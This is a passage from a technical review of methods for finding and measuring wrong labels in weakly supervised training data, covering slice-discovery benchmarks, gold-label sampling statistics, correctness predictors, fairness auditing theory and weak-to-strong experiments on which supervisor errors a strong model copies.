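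The same could happen to the team with 100,000 items. Say 200 of its 1,000 gold items are about refunds, and 24 of these have wrong weak labels, which is the usual 12%. A search might return 20 of the 24 as a cluster in which every item is about refunds and every weak label is wrong. If the team then reversed the labels on all 20,000 refund items, it would turn 2,400 errors into 17,600.

Small samples create false slices even when the clustering doesn't use information about errors. If each of 20 clusters has 50 gold labels and a true error rate of 12%, there is a 24% chance that at least one has 12 or more errors among its labels, twice the expected number. With 100 clusters, 10 gold labels in each and the same true error rate, there is a 91% chance that at least one has an observed error rate of 40% or more.

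Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people draw the right conclusion from the output of a slice search. They gave 15 computer science students 40 slices that Domino and PlaneSpot had found in the errors of an object detection model, along with 20 sets of randomly chosen errors. Three students looked at 20 images from each slice or set, and each student described in words a group on which they thought the model did badly. This produced 180 descriptions.

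The researchers checked a description by collecting other images that matched it and measuring the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if the model was at least 20 points less accurate on these images than on a comparison sample of the same kind of object. They found enough matching images to do this for 136 of the descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fit the description, out of 20 |
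|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. This model had real weaknesses, and a random sample of its errors would include examples of some of them, so the 35% is not the rate at which people correctly describe a slice in structureless errors. The 8.8 is more concerning, because it means that people who looked at 20 randomly chosen errors still found a description that fitted nearly half of them.

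A coherent slice was no more likely to be a real weakness. Among the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. The three students gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones. The study is small, and experts who know their data might do better than students. Still, it undermines the common practice of accepting a slice because its members obviously have something in common.

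A real weakness can also get the wrong description. Earlier work found that an image classifier relied on people's hands to recognize tench, a kind of fish, which suggested that it would fail on tench that nobody was holding. Plumb and colleagues collected 40 new photos each of tench in people's hands, in nets and underwater. The classifier recognized 40 of the fish in hands, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those underwater. The problem seems to be water rather than the absence of hands, although 40 photos of each kind is thin evidence.

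### Newer methods

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, replaced clustering with a direct search for a group of items that have high loss and are close neighbours. Each item $i$ has a loss $l_i$ and a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that says how far it belongs to the slice, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if item $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of item $i$ and 0 otherwise. The method chooses the weights that maximize

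$$\sum_i w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

where $n$ is the number of items, $\alpha$ caps the size of the slice and $\lambda$ sets how much closeness counts relative to loss. On 886 settings from the public version of Domino's benchmark, precision-at-10 improved from 36% to 47% for correlation slices, from 53% to 61% for rare slices and from 52% to 61% for noisy-label slices, in each case compared with Domino. PlaneSpot, the best method in all three of Plumb and colleagues' experiments, came last on every type. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore a poor reason to rely on a single method.

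The method also works on text. For a classifier that caught 61% of toxic comments overall, it found a group, mostly comments defending minorities, in which the classifier caught only 25%. But all 886 settings contain a known slice, and the method assumes that one exists. Yu and colleagues prove that the best solution uses the full size allowance $\alpha n$. With an allowance of 5% and 1,000 gold items, the method will return 50 items even if the errors are random.

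*CB-SLICE* clusters a model's scores for named concepts such as "blonde hair", using only the items the model gets wrong and the concepts that most influence those errors. On four datasets with known slices, its precision-at-10 was between 0.78 and 1.0, while Domino's on the same models was between 0.41 and 0.86. CB-SLICE's scores are the highest on any of the benchmarks here, but the test was favorable because the list of concepts in all four datasets included the attributes that defined the slices, such as the background in a dataset of land and water birds. A team that could list the relevant attributes in advance could compare error rates for each of them without slice discovery.

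Because the method clusters only errors, it also assigns scattered errors to slices. A score is meant to rank meaningless slices lower, but none of the four datasets tests whether it does so when no real slice exists. In the bird dataset, the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed over water, though researchers routinely treat them as a group on which classifiers fail. Many of the failures in one slice came from birds that the model wrongly predicted to be medium-sized.

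*GH-ESD* uses a language model to propose conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a vision-language model to score how well each object fits each condition. It keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It can therefore find slices whose members are not neighbours in any embedding, as long as the language model proposes the condition and the vision-language model can recognize it. Its precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method. Conditions based on the language model's general knowledge reached 0.62 by themselves, while those derived from the dataset reached 0.21.

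Three experts defined the 21 slices in the GH-ESD benchmark after looking through the errors of several detectors. The researchers then replaced every prediction outside these slices with the correct answer. This removed all scattered errors, so the benchmark doesn't test how the method handles them. Even without them, about a quarter of the 102 slices the method returned matched none of the experts' slices. Scattered errors would probably add more unmatched slices, because the method looks at many small groups of objects and keeps a condition if the trend in any one group is steep enough. A stricter variant, which uses rank correlation and corrects for the number of conditions tested, performed just as well and would be the safer choice.

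None of the benchmarks in this section includes a dataset with errors but no slice. Domino's simulated classifiers come closest, since they make random errors outside the slice, but there is always a slice, and Plumb and colleagues always created at least one. The published results therefore don't show how often these methods report a slice that doesn't exist when a team's errors really are scattered.

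### Checks to run before concluding that no slice exists

Both kinds of mistake affect how much an empty search proves. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a slice exists, $d$ the probability that the search finds it if it does, and $f$ the probability that the search reports a slice when there is none. After an empty search, the probability that a slice exists is

$$\frac{(1-d)\,p}{(1-d)\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

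If $p$ is 50%, $d$ is 36% as in Domino's benchmark, and there are no false alarms, an empty search lowers the probability that a slice exists only from 50% to 39%. With a $d$ of 88%, PlaneSpot's rate on synthetic images, the probability would fall to 11%. False alarms make an empty search less informative, and if $f$ is as high as $d$, the search doesn't change the probability at all.

One way to raise $d$ is to repeat the search with a second embedding. When Plumb and colleagues ran Domino on the network's own representation, it found 80% of the synthetic slices, compared with 64% using CLIP. But on the photographs in Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, CLIP was nearly 15 points better than the classifier's own representation. Since the better choice varies with the data, a team should try both an outside embedding and, if the supervisor is a model, its internal states.

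The team should also vary the number of clusters. More clusters can separate a slice from the correctly labeled items that dilute it, but they leave fewer gold labels in each cluster and so produce more false alarms. To confirm a suspicious cluster, the team can describe it in words, draw 50 new items that fit the description without looking at their weak labels, and have experts label them. About 30 of the weak labels will be wrong if the supervisor fails on 60% of the group, compared with about 6 if the group is ordinary.

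The most informative check is to plant a slice and see whether the search finds it. The team picks a property that a simple rule can detect, such as any mention of a delivery date, and that holds for about 5% of the items. Around 50 gold items will have it, and about 6 of their weak labels will already be wrong. The team reverses 24 of the 44 correct labels, which raises the slice's error rate to 60%, and runs the search again with the same settings. Someone who doesn't know the property then decides whether any of the returned clusters is a slice. This makes the test stricter than the published benchmarks, where the evaluator already knows what to look for.

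Repeating this with 20 different properties gives an estimate of $d$ for the team's own data, embedding and gold sample. If the search finds all 20 planted slices, the team can be 95% confident that $d$ is above 86% for slices of that size and strength. The team can also use the planted slices to choose settings, if it keeps some back for the final estimate.

The team can estimate $f$ by randomly reassigning the 120 errors in the gold sample to other gold items with the same true answers, changing the weak labels to match, and searching again. Any slice the search then reports is a false alarm. If the reassigned errors regularly produce clusters as striking as those in the real data, the real clusters are not evidence of a slice.

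The planted properties should include some that embeddings often underweight, such as negation or the size of a number, because a search that finds topics easily may miss these. Reversing labels doesn't change the supervisor's internal states or its confidence, so the check may underestimate a search that relies on them. The estimate applies only to slices like the planted ones. A team whose search finds slices of 5% but not of 2% can't rule out a group of 2,000 items with a 60% error rate, which would account for 1,200 wrong labels, a tenth of the total.

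## Using gold labels to measure and predict the remaining error

The team needs to know how many wrong labels remain, whether or not a search found any slices. It can measure this directly with gold labels, and the measurement is valid even if the search missed everything.

### Measuring the total

The team draws items at random, has experts label them, and counts how many of the corrected weak labels are wrong. If a share $p$ of all the labels is wrong, the 95% margin of error for a sample of $n$ items is about

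$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 12% of the supervisor's labels are wrong, an estimate from 1,000 gold labels has a margin of error of 2 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 10% and 14%. The margin hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so the same 1,000 labels would be enough for a million items.

| True error rate | Margin with 500 labels | With 1,000 | With 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
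| 12% | 2.8 points | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4% | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The structure of the errors doesn't affect the estimate of the error rate. Each random draw has a 12% chance of selecting a wrong label, whether the 12,000 errors fill two clusters or an adversary scattered them with a secret key. The number of errors in the sample therefore has the same distribution in both cases, so the estimate can't be used to locate the errors.

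The team needs to measure the remaining error on gold labels that it did not use to make the correction. Suppose 12% of the weak labels are wrong and the errors are evenly spread. The team divides the data into 500 small clusters, gets gold labels for two examples in each, and reverses all the weak labels in any cluster where both of those examples were weakly labeled wrong. About 7 clusters will qualify by chance. Measured on the same gold labels, the error rate appears to fall to 10.6%, but it actually rises to 13.1%.

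Holding back half of the gold labels avoids this but widens the margin of error. Another option is cross-fitting, in which the team splits the gold items into five parts and measures the error in each part after a correction based on the other four. This uses all 1,000 labels for measurement, but each correction is based on only 800, so the result will slightly overstate the error that remains after a correction based on all 1,000.

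A random sample is a poor way to measure a small improvement. If a correction changes 2,000 labels, only about 20 of them will be in a gold sample of 1,000. Drawing 200 gold labels from the changed items alone works better. If 70% of those changes are right, the correction removed a net 800 errors, give or take 250.

Non-random sampling and mistakes in the gold labels can both bias the estimate, however large the sample is. If experts skip the 5% of items they find unclear, and 40% of the weak labels on those items are wrong, the estimate will be about 10.5% instead of 12%. If experts label every sampled item but are wrong on 2% of them, independently of the supervisor, the measured rate rises to 13.5%. If their mistakes all fall on items that the supervisor also gets wrong, the measured rate drops to 10%.

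Some labels also count as errors only because of how the task defines the correct answer. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected human labels for the CIFAR photographs and found that many of the labels counted as wrong named something in the picture. When a man was holding a flatfish, the official label was usually "flatfish", but annotators tended to choose "man".

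### Small slices

A slice with 1% of the items will have about 10 of the 1,000 gold labels. If 40% of its weak labels are wrong, the team has a 62% chance of seeing four or more errors among those 10. In an ordinary slice, with an error rate of 12%, the chance is 2.4%. A team that checks 100 slices of this size and flags any with at least four errors should expect about two false alarms and will miss more than a third of the bad slices. The overall error estimate won't reveal them either, since one such slice raises the total error rate by only 0.3 points.

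More gold labels help, but collecting them is expensive. With 40 per slice, or 4,000 in total, the team can raise the threshold to 13 errors. It will then catch 87% of slices with a 40% error rate, with about a 5% chance of any false alarms among 100 ordinary slices.

The team can use fewer labels by working in two stages. If it flags every slice with at least three errors among its first 10 labels, it will catch 83% of the bad slices and also flag about 11% of the ordinary ones. Collecting 40 fresh labels for each flagged slice then takes fewer than 500 labels, while bringing every slice up to 40 would take 3,000 extra labels.

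Neither approach works for the 600 ambiguous words in the name-lookup example, most of which have no gold label. Errors on the unlabeled words might be predictable from errors on the labeled ones, but only if the words share a relevant property.

### Testing whether errors are predictable

To combine evidence in this way, the team can train a correctness predictor on some of the gold items and test it on the others. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, explain how to turn this into a statistical test of whether two samples differ, in this case the items with right labels and the items with wrong ones.

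1. Take equal numbers of items from the two samples and mark each item with its sample.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the mark.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare the accuracy with what guessing would give. If the samples don't differ, the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2.

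If the classifier's true accuracy is $\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ and the test set has $n_{te}$ items, the probability that the test detects the difference (its power) is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n_{te}} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate that the team accepts. The 1,000 gold labels contain only about 120 errors, so a balanced dataset has 240 items, and half of these make a test set of 120. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the power is 96% for a classifier with 65% accuracy, 71% for one with 60%, and 29% for one with 55%.

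A flexible classifier can find more complicated patterns but needs more training data, which leaves less for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with one layer of 20 hidden units and saw no significant improvement from larger networks. Their network distinguished five pairs of research fields every time, with between 138 and 394 test articles. But right and wrong labels from one supervisor will usually be harder to tell apart than articles from different fields, which use different vocabulary.

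*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two drawbacks of this kind of test: it can't use the whole sample to compute its result, which makes it unsuitable for small datasets, and it loses power because accuracy moves in discrete steps. A team with 1,000 gold labels can reduce both problems by cross-fitting, which scores every gold item with a classifier that did not train on it, and by replacing accuracy with the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

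With 120 wrong labels and 880 right ones, chance alone will rarely produce an AUC above 0.55. To get a more exact threshold, the team can shuffle the "right" and "wrong" marks among gold items that have the same weak label, repeat the whole procedure a few hundred times, and see how high the AUC goes.

The test detects some kinds of error better than others. In the example of the dropped feature $Z$, a predictor given $Z$ has an AUC of 0.92, while one given only the embedding stays at 0.5. For the supervisor with a slight preference for longer answers, the best possible AUC from length alone is 0.57. A single slice with 1% of the items and a 40% error rate yields an AUC of 0.51, so counting errors within the slice detects it better.

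### Trust Functions

*Trust Functions* has the strongest results for correctness predictors in weak-to-strong training. The supervisor, called the teacher, is a small language model. The predictor is a small neural network that takes the teacher's hidden state (the list of numbers in its last layer) at the final token of its answer and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the predictor on items with gold labels, usually from a different dataset with the same format. They then used it to score the teacher's answers on the target data and kept the answers with the highest scores. Purity is the share of kept answers that were right.

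| Task | Teacher | AUC | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (OMNI-MATH) | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Gemma3-1B | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The general knowledge result is probably too favorable. It averages five benchmarks, and on three of them, OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC, the AUC was above 0.99. The predictor had learned from about 100,000 training questions for another benchmark, MMLU, whose auxiliary training data includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the predictor may have already seen many of the same questions. The AUCs on the other two benchmarks, 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA, are a better guide to performance on new data.

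The researchers then trained larger students on the selected weak labels and compared them with students trained on the same number of gold labels. In 21 comparisons, the students trained on selected weak labels did significantly better in 5 and significantly worse in 7, and the other 9 showed no significant difference. Their best result was in chess, where a 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on selected weak labels, 39.9% after training on gold labels and 38.1% after training on unselected weak labels. But with a different family of models, a 13-billion-parameter student solved 41.5% with selected weak labels and 54.5% with gold labels.

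The phrase "near-lossless" in the paper's title therefore fits most but not all of its results. In the general knowledge and mathematics experiments, the researchers also used the target dataset's true answers to decide how many labels to keep. A team without those answers would have to choose the number some other way.

Three further experiments, all on chess, are useful for planning. The first varied the number of gold labels used to train the predictor. The AUC was 0.76 with 100 labels, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. If a supervisor's hidden states are as informative as those in this experiment, a team can therefore build a useful predictor with 1,000 gold labels.

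In the second experiment, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.74 when the predictor used the teacher's state at the last token of the question, before the teacher had answered. Averaging the states over the whole answer gave 0.77. Slice discovery typically clusters an embedding of the input alone. Errors that look scattered in that embedding may be easy to predict from the supervisor's state after it answers.

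In the third, the researchers compressed the state from 1,024 numbers to 256, and the AUC rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93. With only 16 numbers, it was still 0.87. They used 50,000 gold labels, but compression should help even more when labels are scarce, because a smaller input reduces overfitting.

The scores do not transfer to a different kind of task. A predictor trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. A team that trains a predictor on a task where gold labels are easy to get therefore still needs some gold labels from the target task to check it.

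They are also necessary to find out how many errors remain above a given score. If $n$ gold items have scores above a threshold and a share $\hat{r}$ of their weak labels is wrong, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true share is at most

$$\hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance. A team that tries many thresholds and picks the best must correct for the chance that one looks good by luck, most simply by dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. *Trust Functions* set a target error rate of at most 10% and used 3,000 gold labels and 3,000 candidate thresholds. After this correction, the lowest bound was 15.1%, so no threshold met the target. The paper suggests either trying only 100 thresholds or using half of the gold labels to choose a threshold and the other half to compute its bound.

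An exact binomial bound would also help, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare. With 4 errors among 200 gold items and a $\delta$ of 10%, Hoeffding's bound is 9.6% and the exact one is about 4%.

### Human supervisors

A person has no hidden states to read, so a predictor of human errors has to use the item itself and records such as who labeled it and how long they took. This can work only if human errors depend on the item, and Wei and colleagues found that they do. They had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong on 9% of images.

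At least one of the three labels was wrong for 40% of the images. If the workers' mistakes had been unrelated, this figure would have been 44%, so workers tended to mislabel the same images. To check whether this was only because some classes are harder than others, Wei and colleagues divided the images of each true class into five clusters and estimated how workers labeled each cluster. They then generated artificial labels with the same error rates for each class but no dependence on the image. The human labels differed from the artificial ones far more than two sets of artificial labels differed from each other, with a p-value of $1.8 \times 10^{-36}$.

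That p-value exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because it treats ten repetitions with the same human labels as independent. The conclusion that the dependence exists is still convincing, but the p-value doesn't measure how large it is. Each cluster had about 1,000 images with known answers, and a team with 50 gold labels per cluster might not detect the dependence.

### What it means when no predictor works

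If the team's correctness predictor gets an AUC of 0.51, this shows only that one kind of model, with one kind of input and 1,000 gold labels, couldn't predict the errors.

The theory of algorithmic fairness makes this precise, since an auditor who looks for groups that a classifier treats badly has much the same problem as a team that looks for a supervisor's errors. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, define a prediction as unbiased relative to a class of tests. Let $f(X)$ be the predicted probability that an item's weak label is wrong, and let $E$ be 1 for a wrong label, as before. The prediction is multiaccurate for a class $C$ if, for every test $c$ in the class,

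$$\mathbb{E}\left[c(X)\,(f(X) - E)\right] \le \alpha$$

A test might be 1 inside a slice and 0 outside it, or the negative of this. If $f$ is 0.12 for every item and satisfies the condition, no prediction available from the class is better than the overall error rate, to within $\alpha$. If a slice with 10% of the items has a 40% error rate, this $f$ violates the condition when $\alpha$ is below 0.028. If a slice with the same error rate has only 1% of the items, $f$ violates the condition when $\alpha$ is below 0.0028.

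It would be ideal to include every possible test in the class, but Kim and colleagues point out that the condition would then require knowing the right answer for each individual input, which no small sample can provide. For a finite class, the number of gold labels needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log |C| + \log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. The size of the class matters less than one might expect. With 100 yes/no properties, there are about 63 million groups defined by a combination of four of them, and $\log |C|$ is 18, compared with 3 for 20 clusters. Small slices are much more expensive, because reducing $\alpha$ from 0.028 to 0.0028 multiplies the number of labels by 100.

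When the errors do follow a pattern in the representation, a small labeled sample can be enough to find it. Kim and colleagues audited a classifier that guessed people's gender from photographs. It was wrong on 9.9% of faces in a balanced dataset and on 39.8% of dark-skinned women. The auditor was a linear regression fitted to the classifier's errors on 855 labeled faces, with no information about race or gender. Five rounds of correction using the auditor reduced the error rate for dark-skinned women to 12.5%.

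The choice of representation made a modest difference. The overall error rate fell to 3.9% with an encoder that had learned to reconstruct images, and to 4.3% or 5.1% with one of the classifier's own last two layers. Kim and colleagues suggest that a network trained for one task may discard features, such as skin color, that help explain its mistakes.

A pattern can also be too hard to find even when it is simple and there is enough data. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns, Neel and colleagues describe a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so checking one attribute at a time reveals nothing, as with tone and verdict in the earlier example. They proved that searching for groups like these is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does better than guessing whenever some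 rule in a given class does, without assuming that any rule fits the data well.

The connection is easy to see in a balanced sample, where half of the weak labels are wrong. Suppose a group contains a share $a$ of the sample and has an error rate of $\frac{1}{2} + b$. Someone who guesses "wrong" for every item in the group and "right" for every other item will be correct with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2ab$$

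Finding a group with an unusual error rate is therefore the same as finding a way to predict errors better than guessing.

Weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for simple classes such as combinations of yes/no attributes. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find the group if one exists. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that even determining whether such a group exists is hard. Guarantees are possible if the data follow certain well-behaved distributions, and an auditor can test whether they do, but text embeddings are unlikely to follow such distributions.

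These are worst-case results, and Kearns and colleagues found that ordinary regression worked well as an auditor on real data. They also warn that any imperfect classifier looks unfair to the group of people it misclassified. A class of groups rich enough to describe every possible group will therefore always contain a "slice" with a 100% error rate, so a team has to choose the class before it looks at the errors.

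A report of a null result should therefore include the model, its input, the number of gold labels and a margin of error for the AUC. The team should also train the predictor on 250, 500 and 1,000 gold labels to see whether the AUC is still rising as labels are added. If it is, as it was in the chess experiments, a predictor trained on more gold labels will probably find more of the remaining error.

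Repeated labels can show how much there is to predict. Suppose the same group of annotators labels 1,000 items a second time, without seeing the first labels, and the two labels differ on a share $D$ of the items. For a yes/no task with an overall error rate of 12%, the variance of the error rate $r_X$ from one input to another is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_X) = 0.1056 - \frac{D}{2}$$

If the errors are random slips, the two labels will differ on 21% of items and the variance will be zero. In the example with the feature $Z$, they differ on 11.4% of items, and the formula gives the variance that $Z$ explains even if the team doesn't know what $Z$ is. An AUC near 0.5 together with a large variance means that the supervisor's errors depend on the item in a way that the predictor can't detect. The method needs a supervisor that can give different answers to the same item, because a model that always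 repeats its answer has a $D$ of zero whatever the cause of its errors.

### The matched-pairs test

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for the related question of whether a person uses information that a set of recorded features leaves out. Let $X$ be the features, $\hat{Y}$ the person's judgement and $Y$ the true outcome. If the person has no additional information, $\hat{Y}$ and $Y$ are independent given $X$.

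1. Find pairs of cases with identical or nearly identical features.
2. Measure how accurate the person's judgements are on these cases.
3. For each pair, swap the two judgements with probability 1/2, and measure the accuracy again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and count how often the swapped judgements do at least as well as the real ones (ties count half).

If the person knows only the features, their real judgements should be about as accurate as a typical set made by swapping judgements between cases with identical features. If swapping nearly always makes the judgements less accurate, the person can tell apart cases that look identical in the data.

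Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, using the nine inputs to a standard risk score as features. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, and 55% of their decisions were right in hindsight. A simple rule that admitted patients with a score above 7 was right for 79%, although it missed many more of the patients who needed care. Yet the doctors were using information that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions would have given a worse result in 42 pairs and a better one in only 2.

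A team could run this test with the embedding as $X$, the weak label as $\hat{Y}$ and the gold label as $Y$, but the result would not reveal much about errors, because a supervisor who is right 88% of the time will usually know something that the embedding doesn't make obvious. The test is more useful if two annotators have labeled the gold items, because the team can then check whether both make mistakes on the same items more often than the embedding can explain. To do this, the team pairs gold items that have the same true answer and similar embeddings, randomly swaps the second annotator's errors within pairs, and counts the items that both annotators get wrong.

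If both annotators have the weakness for $Z$ but otherwise err independently, they will both be wrong on about 63 of the 1,000 gold items. Since the embedding contains no information about $Z$, swapping breaks the connection in about half of the pairs, and the count falls to about 39 on average. A count of 63 would almost never occur by chance. If both annotators were making random slips, they would both be wrong on about 14 items before and after swapping. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same item, the second annotator could be a different model, although two models with different weaknesses might show no connection even if both make systematic errors.

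The main difficulty is finding good pairs. The hospital data had 1,000 identical pairs because the nine features took few values, but no two items in a dataset of texts are likely to have the same embedding. If the judgements depend on the small differences that remain, the test can raise false alarms. Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. With $L$ pairs and $K$ sets of swapped judgements, the false alarm rate is at most

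$$\alpha + \left(1 - (1-\varepsilon^*)^L\right) + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

where $\varepsilon^*$ measures how far the worst pair is from being interchangeable. It is zero for identical pairs. Even if it is only 0.001, the middle term is 39% for 500 pairs, and the guarantee is worthless. They acknowledge that the test doesn't scale naturally to features with many dimensions.

A team could avoid this by pairing items that get almost the same score from its correctness predictor, instead of matching them on the whole embedding. Alur and colleagues mention a similar case, in which $X$ is the output of a particular algorithm. The test then shows whether the errors depend on anything the predictor misses, whether or not that information is in the embedding. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) extends the idea to a class of predictors. It groups inputs so that every predictor in the class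 is only weakly related to the outcome within each group, then looks for human judgements that still help predict the outcome there.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that conditional independence is untestable without further assumptions. If a test keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5% for every continuous distribution in which the features explain the whole connection, its chance of detecting a real hidden connection is also at most 5%. This is because a very fine detail of the features could produce the same data as something outside them. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) describes this as a blind spot, since for every real hidden connection there is a case without one that the test cannot distinguish from it.

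Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, shows that the problem persists even if the false alarm rate only has to settle at 5% as the sample grows. Some hidden connections remain almost undetectable however much data there is. But Sutherland also constructs a test that meets this weaker requirement, does better than chance at detecting any hidden connection, and is eventually certain to detect any stronger than a chosen threshold.

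The usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that judgements change little between inputs with similar features. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) uses smoothness to justify shuffling within small regions of the feature space, much as the matched-pairs test swaps within pairs. For weak labels, this is close to the noise clusterability assumption that correction by slice relies on. Smoothness fails if a supervisor reacts to a single "not" that barely moves the embedding. The test may then report that a feature is missing from the embedding when it is present.

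## Which errors a strong model copies from its supervisor

Even if a slice search and a correctness predictor both find nothing, about 12,000 of the team's 100,000 labels are still wrong. How much harm they do depends on the strong model, which is trained to predict the weak label from the input. If it can't detect anything that separates wrong labels from right ones, the best it can do is learn the answer the supervisor usually gives to inputs of that kind, which is normally the true one. If it can detect what makes the supervisor fail, it will learn to fail in the same way. The team's embedding doesn't affect this, because the strong model uses its own representation.

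### Experiments with controlled errors

Burns and colleagues tested the idea by constructing weak labels with errors that were easy or hard to imitate. In the simplest version, the strong model was a linear classifier on the frozen internal representation of a medium-sized language model, and the task was to judge answers to science questions. The supervisors were also linear classifiers, but they used only the first $k$ numbers in the representation. The strong model used all the numbers, so it could in principle reproduce any supervisor exactly.

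The supervisors trained on correct answers to 10,000 questions and then labeled another 13,000. Strong models trained on these labels were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. On new questions, the strong models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some of the supervisors' mistakes.

Burns and colleagues then replaced these labels with correct answers and reversed random ones until the accuracy matched that of the original labels. Strong models trained on the new labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The strong model became about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the added errors, so training had removed the random errors and kept the rest.

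A second set of experiments used fine-tuned language models and compared six patterns of error at equal accuracy. One was the output of a real weak model. For the other five, the researchers started from correct labels and reversed some of them:

- random items
- the items with the longest text
- the items with the shortest text
- the items on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
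- the items on which that model was most confident and right

The PGR varied widely between error patterns. With random errors, the strong model often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's errors, it often improved for a while and then started to learn the mistakes. When the errors were on the longest texts, it learned them much sooner. An audit that compares error rates across clusters can miss errors like these, because clusters that follow subject matter would each contain some long texts and have similar error rates.

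In the most extreme experiment, Burns and colleagues made the weak labels trivial to imitate by adding to every question a sentence in which a speaker gives the weak label as an opinion and asks what the model thinks. The questions and the accuracy of the labels stayed the same, but the average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The auxiliary confidence loss, an extra training term that usually helps, raised it only to 0.05.

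Errors made by real weak models are harder to copy than that. Larger strong models agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, especially on items the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when fine-tuning data is limited. But the strong models do copy some errors, and *Trust Functions* notes that a gap between them and models trained on true labels has persisted in later work.

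Burns and colleagues also warn that this may make their results too optimistic about human supervision. Language models learn from human-written text, so a very capable model may be good at predicting what a person would say, even when the person is wrong. In that respect, human errors may be more like the errors in the experiment with the added sentence than like random errors.

### How many wrong labels a model can tolerate

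Random errors can be very common before they change what a model learns. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculated the limit for an ideal classifier, one that learns the exact probability of each label for each input. Suppose there are $c$ classes and each label has a probability $\epsilon$ of changing to one of the other classes, chosen at random. If $m^*_k(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ truly belongs to class $k$, the probability that its label says $k$ is

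$$m_k(x) = \left(1 - \frac{c\,\epsilon}{c-1}\right) m^*_k(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{c-1}$$

As long as the factor in brackets is positive, the most probable true class is also the most probable label, so the classifier still chooses correctly. The factor reaches zero when

$$\epsilon = \frac{c-1}{c}$$

Oyen and colleagues call this the tipping point. It is 50% for a yes/no task, 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. If the wrong labels for each class are limited to $s$ other classes, the tipping point falls to $s/(s+1)$, which is 50% when the supervisor confuses each class with only one other. For a yes/no task with 12% wrong labels, the first formula becomes $0.12 + 0.76\,m^*$, which is the same conversion that a global error table makes.

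These limits apply when the error rate doesn't depend on the input. Oyen and colleagues tested cases where it does by generating points in two dimensions from up to ten classes and training a small neural network on 100 points per class. The most damaging errors were on points far from any boundary between classes, which are normally the easiest to classify. Accuracy fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. Errors that are rare overall can outnumber the correct labels in one region, and the network then learns a false boundary around it. The damage came from some inputs being more likely than others to get a wrong label. When every input had the same chance of an error and only the choice of wrong class depended on the input, the network did no worse than with errors that depended on the class.

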